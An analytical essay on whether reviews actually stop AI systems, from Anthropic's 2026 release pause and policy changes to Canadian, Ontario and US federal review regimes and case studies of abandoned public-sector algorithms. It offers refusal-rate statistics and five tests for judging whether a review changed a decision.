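Anthropic's chief executive announced a broader restriction in an essay on 30 November. The company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models", the most capable models of their time, until it could improve its misuse classifiers (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had found that these classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, were "not yet at the standard" that stronger models needed.

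The essay also announced a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining the next model. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, so that model does not exist yet. Johnson's article treats the six weeks as a delay in releasing a finished model, but Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, separates training from the availability of current models. The company's 2026 decisions restricted different things:

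| Decision | What Anthropic held back | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | General access | Use by staff and more than 50 outside organisations |
| Release pause, announced in November | General release of new frontier models | Sales of existing models |
| Internal limit, announced in November | Full use of one model by staff | Limited use and further testing |
| Training delay, announced in November | Pretraining of the next model until January at the earliest | Sales of existing models and other research |

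The release pause is the closest of the four to a failed gate, because the company tested a safeguard, found it inadequate and postponed launches. However, in the passage that Johnson quotes, Amodei does not name the models, give the filters' error rates or say how good the filters must become. When the pause ends, outsiders will not be able to tell whether the filters improved or the company lowered its standard.

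A filter may have to stop nearly every attempt to misuse a model, because attackers can try again. If it stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one through. To keep that chance below 5%, the filter would have to stop about 99.95% of attempts. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker can learn from each refusal and the company can close the account.

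A stricter filter also blocks more legitimate work. The pass mark should therefore set both the minimum share of attacks the filter must stop and the maximum share of legitimate requests it may block. With only one of these limits, a company could pass by blocking almost everything, or could loosen the filter whenever customers complained.

### What a delay costs

These decisions are the best argument for letting companies review themselves. In April, Anthropic had a finished product that customers would have paid for, and none of its own rules prevented the sale. It has also slowed work on future models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety work, after moving dozens in the preceding months.

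Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that responsible practices spread because companies compete for the same recruits and customers. He writes that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite a short-term disadvantage, but adds that at other times it does not.

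The costs of holding back a model are hard to measure from outside the company. According to Nolan, Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the November announcement. The rise may have had other causes, but it does not suggest that investors expected the delay to be expensive.

A delay can also have less effect on safety than its length suggests. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model to estimate that the six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

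The group expects more from another experiment announced in the essay, in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop later ones. It predicts that if the company continued this wait as AI took over AI research, full automation of that research would be delayed by about two weeks. The forecasts are uncertain, but they illustrate why reviewers should ask which activity stops and what staff can do in the meantime.

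### Changing the promise to pause

The main argument against self-review is that a company can change the rules when they become inconvenient. In its first scaling policy, in 2023, Anthropic accepted that it might have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment. Anthropic removed this commitment in February 2026.

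In its policy, Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. In a statement reported by Firstpost, it also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

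In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies likewise wrote that each company faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. That makes Anthropic's explanation more believable, but it also means that companies are most likely to break a promise to pause when competition is strongest, even though strong competition makes a pause more necessary.

The revised policy still includes promises to delay. They apply to models able to automate AI research, in two situations:

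- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- **Its competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety argument. It will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

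Neither promise covers the situation the company fears, a close race in which one competitor is careless. In that situation, it says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause. The November decisions show that it is willing to delay, but it could have chosen otherwise.

Companies can also change their thresholds. In April, Anthropic acknowledged in the system card that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already met the threshold for helping expert teams develop new chemical or biological weapons. It considered that reading too broad and said it would probably revise the wording. Seven weeks later, it changed the threshold to require that a model be able to replace a world-leading specialist of a kind of whom only a few hundred exist.

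The revision may well describe the danger better. In tests, neither biologists using the model nor the model working alone produced a plan without critical flaws. The company also explained the problem before changing the wording. But it rewrote the threshold after testing a model that arguably met it, and an outsider would have found the change easier to trust if someone without a stake in the release had made it. (Changes to the policy need approval from the board, in consultation with a trust set up to protect the company's public mission.)

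The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement against Anthropic on 18 November, the day before the company first sold shares to the public. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning about the danger, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, count more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates.

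The criticism of the pledges is mostly right. Anthropic replaced an unconditional promise to pause with a conditional one, and many close observers considered the old commitment broken, as Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The word "quietly" is unfair, because the company announced the new policy on its website and keeps a public list of revisions. Some changes also strengthened oversight, such as letting the trust demand an outside review of a risk report. A list of policy changes is not enough to settle the much broader question of whether the company is "safe". Some signatories run or helped found other AI companies, so not all of them are disinterested.

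Anthropic and some of its critics both question leaving release decisions to companies alone. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself while Anthropic is winning the race. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the government to be able to block the release and internal use of models that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland expects government decisions to involve disputed judgements, but prefers them to trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. The US government may already have intervened in this way. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, describes it taking Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days in June 2026 and then restricting OpenAI's.

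Even without a new law, a company could make its review rules harder to change. It could set the thresholds and required safeguards for each model before training begins, and apply any looser version only to the next model. If a test turned out to be badly designed, the company could ask an outside reviewer to approve an exception and publish the reason. The company could still correct its rules, but executives waiting to release a model could no longer relax them for that model on their own.

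## How often compulsory reviews stop a system

Anthropic could loosen its release rules because it had written them. Public bodies often have to follow rules set by others, such as a treasury or a city council, which require a review of every system of a certain kind. These compulsory reviews should show how many systems were proposed, which lists of cancelled systems don't, and so make it possible to calculate a refusal rate, the share of proposals that reviewers refuse.

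Neither Canada nor the US federal government publishes enough information to calculate how often compulsory reviews stop a system. But their records show several ways a system can leave the review process without anyone refusing it.

### Canada's published assessments

Canada has required impact assessments for automated administrative decisions since 2019. CTV News reported in April 2024 that the public register of assessments had 18 entries. World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, counted 22 that August, an average of about four a year across the federal government.

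A refusal is unlikely to appear among the published assessments. Each project needs two assessments, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat asks departments to publish the second as the final result. A department that drops a project between the two has no final result to publish. The directive also excludes systems in test environments, according to the Government of Canada's 2024 text changes. A model that failed its tests and went no further would therefore not appear in the register.

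The published assessments can't be used to estimate how often the process stops a system. World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* notes that departments do not have to work with the Treasury Board team responsible for the assessment, so even central officials may not know.

It is also unclear how often departments skip a required assessment. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that only 4% of 303 automated tools, about 12, had a publicly available government assessment. Some of the 303 tools may play no part in administrative decisions and therefore need no assessment, so the 4% is not a compliance rate.

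Das and colleagues also analysed all 409 systems in the federal AI register launched in November 2025. They found few completed assessments and suggest that departments are not complying with the directive. This evidence is indirect, because many of the systems probably fall outside the directive. About 86% are for government employees and only 21% use personal information, although a tool for employees can still influence someone's visa or benefit.

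The register also has gaps. Only 42 of more than 200 federal organisations appear in it. The register does not list Chinook, a tool used in processing visa, study and work permit applications, under that name. Das and colleagues leave open whether the government excluded the tool or listed it under another name.

A second version of the register, due by the end of 2026, could give the first rough count of federal projects that ended early. The first version lists 44% of its systems, about 180, as in development, and once the second is published, anyone can check which of them have disappeared. The Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* recorded "substantial progress" on the new version in June. The plan promises information about training, success metrics and bias, but does not mention refused or withdrawn projects. Scassa, in *Canada's proposed AI Register*,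 suggested tracking the number of entries over time, but it would be more useful to record what happened to each entry.

### Twenty approved products with errors

Ontario, which has its own rules for AI, shows what can happen when reviewers find faults but have no pass mark. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examines how Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, chose AI scribes, which turn doctor-patient conversations into medical notes. Suppliers had to pass the agency's evaluation to join a list of approved vendors.

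The agency gave every supplier the same two simulated consultations. All 20 products that it went on to approve had made errors:

- 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- 9 made things up, such as a blood test or a referral that nobody had mentioned.
- 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two consultations.

The products could be approved under the scoring rules despite these weaknesses. Accuracy was worth 20 of the 530 points, while a presence in Ontario was worth 159. A supplier needed 371 points in total, and no criterion had a minimum score at that stage. A product could have scored zero for accuracy, security controls and bias controls and still reached the required total, because the other criteria were worth 437 points. The approved products averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy.

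Eleven of the 20 suppliers were approved without submitting an outside audit report or security certificate, and five without submitting a privacy or threat assessment. Supply Ontario has agreed to set minimum scores for future AI purchases, but it rejected the auditor's advice to give accuracy, bias and security more weight.

Calculating a refusal rate from the twenty approvals would also require the number of suppliers that failed. The approvals show that a refusal rate alone would not be enough to judge a review. An agency could refuse half its bidders and still approve a product that records the wrong drug, so it should also publish how many approved systems had known serious faults.

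### The American deadline of April 2026

The US federal rule is stricter on paper, because an agency that cannot make a system comply must stop using it. The rule began with a 2024 memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which set minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety. OMB replaced it with M-25-21 in April 2025. According to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, the new memo merged the rights and safety categories into a single narrower one, "high-impact" AI.

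Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to put the practices in place. These include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring for harm, staff training and a way for people to appeal. If an agency cannot properly reduce the risks, OMB tells it to "cease the use of the AI". An agency can waive a practice for a particular system if following it would seriously impede a critical operation, but it must report the waiver.

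The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses of AI at 56 agencies, according to ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*. FedScoop notes that the inventory excludes the Department of Defense and parts of the intelligence community. Agencies classified 445 of these uses as high-impact, and Government Executive (2026) reports that 215 of those belonged to Veterans Affairs.

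For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done and checked the updated inventories.

| Agency | What happened to its high-impact uses |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed uses. Retired four or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| State | Retired one that had been a pilot. The other two had no information about an appeal process |
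| Labor | Says it paused or discontinued any use that fell short, but gives no number. Lists one high-impact use |
| NASA | Says it removed uses that fell short, but gives no number. Lists one high-impact use, with no completed independent review |
| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one. Its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
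| General Services Administration | Says it has ended none. Its inventory does not classify uses by risk |
| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | Identified none |
| Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | No updated inventory and no reply |

The table contains only five identifiable high-impact uses that an agency retired or moved back, four at Veterans Affairs and one at State. Five is about 1% of 445, which is a poor estimate of the refusal rate because five large departments had published no update, Labor and NASA gave no numbers, and many of the 445 uses were not yet deployed.

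The figures for Veterans Affairs are more useful because they cover deployed uses in a single department. If the 90 compliant uses do not include the four withdrawn ones, the department withdrew 4 of 94, or about 4%. Some of those four may be deployed again, since a use moved to pre-deployment can return once it meets the requirements.

The State Department's retired pilot is the only clear case of non-deployment in the table. A spokesperson said the department had not decommissioned any AI uses, which is consistent with ending a pilot. FedScoop gives no reason for the retirement, so it may have been unrelated to the deadline.

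Waivers were rare. The one that FedScoop describes covers a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. The Energy Department waived the independent review, but it also classified the tool as not high-impact, so the tool should not have needed a waiver. Waivers may have been rare because agencies could follow the rules without much trouble, or because they found it easier to reclassify a system or miss the deadline.

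Any count depends on which version of an inventory it uses. EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) first appeared on 10 February, and the agency's page lists revised files from 7 April and 4 May. A researcher who saved only the latest file could miss a change of classification between versions.

### Votes by city councils

Some American cities, including Seattle and Oakland, require departments to get council approval for surveillance technology. These rules cover equipment such as cameras and number plate readers as well as AI. Councils vote in public, so people outside government can count refusals from agendas and minutes, which they cannot do for decisions made inside a federal agency.

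Counting technologies is better than counting votes, because a council may approve several technologies in one vote. A department that expects to lose may withdraw its request before the meeting, and the record would then show only an item that never reached a vote. Researchers should also separate new purchases from equipment the city already uses, because only refusals of new technology would count as non-deployment. If a council approves all 20 technologies already in use and refuses 2 of 10 new ones, its overall refusal rate is 7%, but its rate for new technology is 20%.

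### What a count of zero can mean

Suppose a review body has approved 40 systems in a row. If it refuses a share *r* of proposals in the long run, and the reviews are independent, the chance of no refusals in 40 is

(1 − *r*)⁴⁰.

This falls to 5% when *r* is about 7%. The "rule of three", the same 3/*n* estimate that applies to missed child protection cases, gives a similar answer, 3/40 or 7.5%. So 40 approvals in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a body that refuses about one proposal in 14. It would take about 300 reviews without a refusal to show that the rate is below 1%. For an agency with only one high-impact use, such as NASA, a single approval would be compatible with a refusal rate as high as 95%. (The rule of three does not work for such small numbers.)

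The calculation is valid only if a refusal would have appeared in the count. Dividing 3 by Canada's 22 published assessments does not show that the refusal rate is below 14%, because projects that stopped earlier had little chance of being published. The General Services Administration says it has ended no uses, but without a classification by risk, nobody can tell how many of its uses the rule covered.

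Reviews are often not independent either. Several Canadian departments have adopted or adapted CANChat, a chatbot built by the country's broadcasting regulator. If 40 reviews covered only 10 products, each reviewed in four departments with the same result, they would count as only 10 observations, and the upper limit would rise from 7% to about 26%.

The refusal rate also depends on the quality of the proposals, so even a reliable rate of zero would not show that the reviewers were lenient. If one proposal in 10 deserved refusal and the reviewers caught them all, the chance of no refusals in 40 proposals would be 1.5%. If they caught half, it would be 13%. If only one proposal in 50 deserved refusal, even perfect reviewers would have a 45% chance of refusing none of the 40.

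### Proposals that never arrive

A compulsory review can prevent bad AI systems without rejecting them, because sponsors may drop weak proposals that they expect to fail it.

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Weak proposals dropped before review | 25 | 0 |
| Proposals reviewed | 75 | 100 |
| Refused | 1 | 1 |
| Weak proposals approved after being fixed | 4 | 0 |
| Weak proposals approved unchanged | 0 | 29 |
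| Refusal rate | 1.3% | 1% |

Agencies A and B refuse systems at almost the same rate, but Agency A's review keeps out or repairs every weak system, while Agency B's stops only one.

Deterrence is also a convenient excuse for a review that refuses nothing, so the review's defenders should have to produce some evidence that it discouraged bad proposals. An agency could record early enquiries that did not lead to a proposal. Canadian departments, for example, could log their compulsory legal consultations, which would include some projects that ended at the concept stage. Researchers could also check whether risky proposals became less common after a rule took effect, preferably by comparing the agencies it covered with similar ones it did not.

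The American deadline provides weak evidence of something similar. Labor and NASA say they removed uses that fell short, and they do not mention an order from OMB. But they give no numbers or reasons, so nobody can tell how many of those uses would have ended anyway.

### Systems approved after changes

Refusal rates also leave out systems that improved because of a review. The West Midlands ethics committee rejected the violence model at a meeting where it also approved three other projects subject to changes. Counting only refusals would record one result from seven reviews and miss changes that may have mattered as much to the people affected.

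To count changes, outsiders need to see the proposal before and after the review. Canada could make this possible with little extra work by publishing both of its required assessments instead of only the second. If the first showed a system deciding cases alone and the second gave the final decision to a person, readers would know that the design had changed, though not why.

Conditions also need a follow-up check. In Ontario, a steering committee endorses AI projects and a council of senior technology officials approves them. The projects are then supposed to be tracked, but the Auditor General of Ontario found that the ministry responsible had not yet set roles, guidelines or timelines for this.

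The same audit covered a service Ontario was introducing that uses facial recognition to verify people's identity online. The supplier had tested it on 214 people, a group it described in its own report as "too small". The ministry did not challenge the test and had no plan for a more representative one. The ministry says that since the audit it has rolled out the service in phases, tested it with more diverse users and let people verify their identity in person. The auditors have not checked this account, but the timing suggests that the outside audit had more effect than the ministry's approval process.

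### Defining a system out of the review

Sponsors can also avoid review by describing a system so that the rule does not apply. The Energy Department's two reclassified uses were Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The department had first called both high-impact, and changing the label exempted them from the required practices. Classifying general office software as low-risk may well be correct, but an agency that reclassifies a system should have to publish its reasons and the name of the official who approved the change.

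An agency's report that it has no high-impact uses may also be unreliable. The Small Business Administration was one of the agencies that had identified none by April. In September its inspector general called for better classification of high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). This does not prove that the agency had missed any, but it is a reason to doubt its count of zero.

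Sometimes a central office narrows the category of systems that need extra scrutiny for everyone. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the government's personnel office thinks AI that helps evaluate job applicants is unlikely to need it. The argument is that a person still makes the decision. But a hiring manager with 500 applications may read only the ones a tool ranks highest, so the tool can determine who has a chance.

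Canadian officials have known about similar problems for years. The Logic's *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk ‘damaging public trust’* describes an unpublished internal review that warned that the federal rules were not broad enough. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists the directive's scope and the timing of publication among the challenges. In Ontario, health providers can avoid the purchasing review entirely by buying AI scribes from suppliers that are not on the approved list.

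Avoidance and deterrence both reduce the number of systems that reach a review, so a drop in proposals could result from either. To tell them apart, someone has to find out what staff use afterwards. The review may have deterred a team that gave up its plan to score benefit claims, but a team that now uses the same scores in a "pilot" with no end date has avoided the review.

An outside auditor could measure avoidance of reviews by reclassifying a random sample of the systems that agencies consider low-risk. The American inventory has 3,166 entries besides the 445 high-impact uses. If the auditor found that 5 of 100 sampled entries should have been high-impact, the best estimate would be about 158 misclassified systems, more than a third of the number that agencies had declared high-impact. The true figure could be from about 50 to 360 because the sample is small.

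## Telling whether a review changed the decision

Even a complete count of refusals would not show how many of the rejected projects would have stopped without a review. Some researchers think formal reviews change decisions because they force organisations to produce evidence. Others think reviews mostly lend respectability to projects that were going ahead anyway, or that decisions change mainly because of outside pressure.

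### The case for formal reviews

The AI Now Institute, an American research group, proposed an algorithmic impact assessment for public agencies, modelled on the environmental impact statement. According to the Social Science Research Council, the process begins before an agency signs any agreement with a supplier, so other officials and the public can examine the technology while the agency can still decline it.

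*An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Selbst, 2021) examines how such assessments would work inside companies. Selbst, a legal scholar, argues that they are most useful when a project's effects are hard to measure, its builders have the expertise to estimate those effects but little incentive to do so, and the public has no other way to find out, a description that fits AI well.

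An assessment can make builders think about harm early and leave a record of what they decided and why. Selbst expects the record to be worth having even if the organisation does not want to improve its design, because lawmakers and the public can use it later. On this view, it is a mistake to judge a review only by whether it changed the project it examined. The English study of child protection models stopped no project, but it published error figures that councils can compare with a supplier's claims.

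The argument is stronger where the law makes a review a condition of approval. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) describes such a rule in Oakland, California. The city council may approve surveillance technology only after considering the recommendation of a Privacy Advisory Commission. The council must also find that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs and that civil liberties are protected.

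Even there, the commission had trouble getting evidence. A duty to disclose evidence does little if nobody has the time or power to enforce it, and the commission's nine members were volunteers with no full-time staff. A lawsuit alleged that the police and the City Attorney's Office had failed to provide documents the commission had requested.

### The case that reviews mostly legitimise

The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in his 1990s book *The Audit Society* that much auditing had become a ritual. Auditors often check whether an organisation has a system of controls, which is easier than checking the quality of its work, and the result reassures people whether or not the work is good. Similarly, an AI project can have a completed questionnaire, a risk register and committee minutes even if its model performs badly.

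Power's later work is less pessimistic. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019) concludes that auditing does not inherently subvert an organisation's values and may enhance them. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) answers critics with a model of how audit trails shape organisations. The need to leave a trail can therefore improve a project if staff have to record something useful, such as a dated pass mark, or merely add paperwork if they only have to tick a box confirming that the team "considered fairness".

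Selbst gives a reason to expect more paperwork than improvement in private firms, which interpret legal duties in terms of their own priorities, chiefly profit and avoiding liability. Selbst draws on the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who found that American employers responded to vague anti-discrimination laws by creating human resources offices, diversity officers and training courses. Judges came to treat these measures as evidence that a firm was obeying the law, even if its workplace was no fairer.

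Selbst expects impact assessments to improve design only in organisations that feel a social obligation, not in those that only want to comply. The article is about companies, but Selbst notes that public agencies also adapt outside requirements to suit their main mission. A welfare office that sees its job as stopping overpayments may treat a rights assessment as one more step towards launching its fraud model.

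Reviews can also come too late to influence the decision. *The Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) reports that most toolkits for responsible AI assume that someone has already decided to build the system. Teams often leave questions about data and feasibility until late, when they have invested in an idea and may be reluctant to consider another. One developer recalled that agency leaders had asked for a model to find fraud where nobody yet suspected any. The developer realised that it would generate more referrals than the agency could investigate. The agency could have worked this out before any modelling by comparing the likely number of referrals with the number of investigators.

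Kawakami and colleagues spent eight months designing an alternative with 32 people from four American public agencies and three advocacy groups. Their guidebook has 132 questions for deciding whether to pursue a proposal at all. After a workshop, the facilitator writes a report with a recommendation, the reasons for it and the main arguments against it. The participants thought requiring consensus would be impractical. When the paper appeared, the agencies were still planning to pilot the guidebook, so it shows what staff want to discuss but not yet whether the discussion stops projects.

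Consultation can also leave a misleading record. Pandey and Saxena analysed 22 documents about AI in Allegheny County, Detroit and Oakland. One Allegheny County document records that the county held six project-specific meetings about its child-risk tool, but not what people said in them. They argue that the official records in all three places kept the kinds of input that did not constrain the authorities and left out demands not to deploy a system.

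A reader who relies only on the official record of a review will tend to underestimate how much opposition there was, and should also look for petitions, letters and press reports from the same months. An objection's absence from the minutes doesn't show that officials ignored it, since they may have acted on it without recording it.

### The case for outside pressure

*The Fall of an Algorithm* covers 40 campaigns to end an algorithm, 24 of which succeeded in at least one place. Johnson and colleagues divide a campaign into six phases:

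| Phase | What happens |
|---|---|
| Discovery | The public learns that a system exists or that it may cause harm |
| Diagnosis | Critics test its output or request documents about its design |
| Dissemination | They spread their findings through the press, protests or social media |
| Dialogue | The organisation responds, sometimes by denying the problem |
| Decision | It repairs the system, leaves it alone or abandons it, or a court or legislature ends it |
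| Death | It replaces the system and deals, or fails to deal, with past harm |

A campaign can repeat phases, skip some or go through them in a different order.

Oregon's human services department had been working for four years on a pilot to predict child maltreatment when the Associated Press published a critical story. A US senator contacted the department about racial bias immediately afterwards, and two weeks after the story the department decided to halt the pilot. Internal reviewers could have stopped the project at any time in those four years. The close timing makes it likely that the story influenced the decision, although it may have done so by pushing officials to act on doubts they already had.

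Outsiders can also produce evidence that the sponsor lacks. In Missouri, legal aid groups and researchers worked with home care nurses to fill out assessments for 1,200 patients, which let them estimate how a proposed algorithm would affect people's care. They could run what was in effect a test before deployment because the state had published its plans. Johnson and colleagues found that early notice sometimes led an organisation to drop a system before it could hurt anyone.

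Most of the abandoned systems ended because the organisation chose to stop, without a court order or a new law. Court cases took years and were expensive. Lawyers for people whose home care Idaho had cut spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts before reaching a settlement. So when outside pressure works, it is usually by getting someone inside the organisation to reconsider.

The study cannot show that pressure does more than formal review. Critics called for an end to the system in all 40 cases, so there are no cases without pressure for comparison. The researchers also favoured cases with plenty of public documentation, so 24 out of 40 is not a success rate for campaigns. They suspect that some organisations had unstated reasons for stopping, such as financial forecasts or shareholder pressure. Chappidi and Singh object that the study treats abandonment as a reaction to harm,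 and therefore explains little about why organisations drop systems that have not harmed anyone.

The two sides disagree partly because they look at different projects. A campaign needs a system that people have heard of, whereas a review can stop one that nobody outside the organisation knows about. Reviews and campaigns can also work together, as when a journalist publishes a test result that officials had been ignoring. The way to tell whether a review changed a particular decision is to look at how that decision was made.

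### Five tests

1. Did anyone write down the conditions before seeing the results?
2. Was the decider separate from the sponsor?
3. Did the decisive evidence come from the review?
4. Would money, politics or law have ended the project anyway?
5. Did the refusal last?

To check whether the conditions for deployment came before the results, a reader needs a dated document, such as a contract, a test plan or the minutes of a meeting. A final report that contains both the conditions and the results is not enough, unless the system failed so badly that any sensible threshold would have ruled it out.

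It is useful for someone other than the sponsor to make the decision, but when the sponsor does decide, a reader learns more from a refusal than from an approval. Sponsors usually want to go ahead, so an approval is little evidence that the review mattered. A sponsor that stops its own project acts against its apparent interest, which suggests that something changed its mind, unless it had already lost interest and wanted a respectable reason to stop.

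To find where the decisive evidence came from, a reader can compare the date the review started with the date of the first mention of the fault that ended the project. In the West Midlands, for example, the project team's own work, rather than the ethics committee's review, revealed the coding error that discredited the violence model.

The hardest test is whether money, politics or law would have ended the project anyway, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the review. Signs that a project was already ending include a budget that nobody renewed, a departing sponsor, a supplier in trouble and a missing legal basis. New money for the same purpose suggests that the project was not already ending. The outcomes of comparable projects that had no review are better evidence than any document about the project itself.

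With such a comparison, the effect of a review can be estimated. Let *r* be the share of reviewed projects that stop, and *n* the share of otherwise similar projects that stop without a review. If the review raises the share that stop, then at least

(*r* − *n*) / *r*

of the stopped projects stopped because of the review. For a rough value of *n*, take the Dutch central government figures, in which about 46% of AI systems with a known outcome never reached regular use, for all reasons together. If a new compulsory review raised this to 60%, it would account for at least 14/60, or 23%, of the stopped projects. An agency that credited the review with every project that stopped would overstate its effect by up to four times. The true share could be higher than 23%, because a review may also rescue some projects that would otherwise have failed, and these hide part of its effect on the rest.

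A revived project often has a new name, so searching for the same supplier, data, staff and purpose helps to show whether a refusal lasted. If the system came back after the organisation fixed the fault and the new version passed the original test, the review still worked. The refusal failed only if the system came back without anyone dealing with the reason for stopping it.

The answers should not be added up into a score, because a badly documented review can stop a dangerous system and one with exemplary dated conditions can change nothing. The first three tests assess the quality of the procedure, and the fourth comes closest to assessing whether the review changed the decision.

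### Applying the tests to six cases

| Case | Conditions first? | Separate decider? | Decisive evidence from review? | Ended anyway? | Lasted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England, child protection models | Yes | No launch to decide on | Yes, for the findings | No launch to stop | Unknown |
| Japan, custody tool | Unknown | No, but outside experts advised | Probably | Probably not | Partly |
| Amsterdam, Smart Check | Aims yes, pass mark unknown | No | Partly | Possibly | Yes, as of 2025 |
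| Baden-Württemberg, PRECOBS | Unknown | No | Probably | Possibly | First stop no, second unknown |
| Gladsaxe, family scores | Unknown | Yes, for the change in the law | No | Yes | Unknown |
| New Zealand, newborn study | Unknown | No | No | Yes | Unknown |

England had the best pass mark of the six, but it couldn't change any decision because no council was waiting to launch one of the models.

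The Japanese case is the best evidence that a review changed a decision. Ministers had asked for faster development and the government had spent about 1 billion yen, so there were political and financial reasons to release the tool. The agency postponed it anyway, and then received more money for AI in the same offices, so a budget cut is an unlikely explanation. The main reason for doubt is that officials already questioned the tool's accuracy before the 100-case test, so the test may have confirmed a suspicion. But without it, the agency would have had a much weaker case for postponing the tool after several years of spending.

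The pilot's bad results gave Amsterdam a reason to stop using the model on applicants. Lighthouse Reports writes that officials ended the project as political pressure grew. That pressure is probably why the team didn't get the extra year it wanted for improvements. If the results had been good, the city would probably have continued Smart Check, since its executive still supported algorithms in general.

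Baden-Württemberg's police stopped using PRECOBS after the first evaluation but began a second trial within a year. The experiment in that trial gave the state better grounds for a final decision. Burglary was also falling, which weakened the case for paying for any such product. The evaluation probably contributed to the decision, but the state might have made the same decision without it.

The municipality of Gladsaxe needed a change in the law for its plan and did not get it. No test of the model is known to have affected the outcome. The case still supports one argument for formal gates, because the need for permission brought the plan before people outside the municipality who could object.

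New Zealand's minister refused the newborn study on principle before it could produce any results, and a politician with a different view could have approved the same proposal. The table therefore lists politics as the cause. The officials' written proposal contributed by describing the plan clearly enough for the minister to see what she was being asked to accept.

In all six cases, the system was taken out of use or never used. These cases can show that a review sometimes changes a decision, but they cannot be used to test the claim that most reviews legitimise decisions rather than change them. The best evidence for that claim would be bad systems that passed review.

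### When a refused system comes back

Johnson and colleagues call the return of an abandoned system "reincarnation", and their main example is PredPol, an American company that sold crime-prediction software. Palo Alto and other cities dropped their contracts, but public records requests revealed that the company still had contracts with dozens of others, many previously undisclosed. One month after the Los Angeles police stopped using the software, the company renamed itself Geolitica. It also dropped the word "predictive" from its slogan, which became "Data-Driven Community Policing". In 2023 another police supplier, SoundThinking, acquired some of Geolitica's intellectual property and kept versions of the prediction software going.

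These cities were decommissioning software they already used, but a supplier turned down after a pilot is in the same position. It still owns a working product and can offer it to the next buyer, who may never learn why the last one refused it. The customer often bears the legal risk as well. When a court found Arkansas's use of a home care algorithm unlawful, the state paid the $460,000 settlement and the algorithm's developer paid nothing.

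Systems that an organisation built itself can return because the data links, code and trained staff remain. West Midlands Police, for example, kept the code after the programme behind its violence model closed. The force may not use it, but restarting would cost less than starting from nothing. Together with the repeated revivals that Chappidi and Singh found, this is good evidence that a refusal often applies only to one version of a system in one place. The evidence does not show how often refused systems return, because nobody has followed a full set of them over time.

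A refusal is more likely to last if the organisation records the reason in a form that someone can check later. A later team could at least test a reason such as "Missed 41 of 100 cases in which senior staff thought the score too low", whereas "Not suitable at this time" gives them nothing to test. If the organisation refused on principle, the record should state that better accuracy would not change the decision.

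### Planning for withdrawal

Public debate about AI tends to focus on whether to develop a system and whether to use it. Kishimoto and Kudo want officials to also ask, at the start, when and how they could withdraw. They call this the "ELSI (ethical, legal and social issues) of withdrawal".

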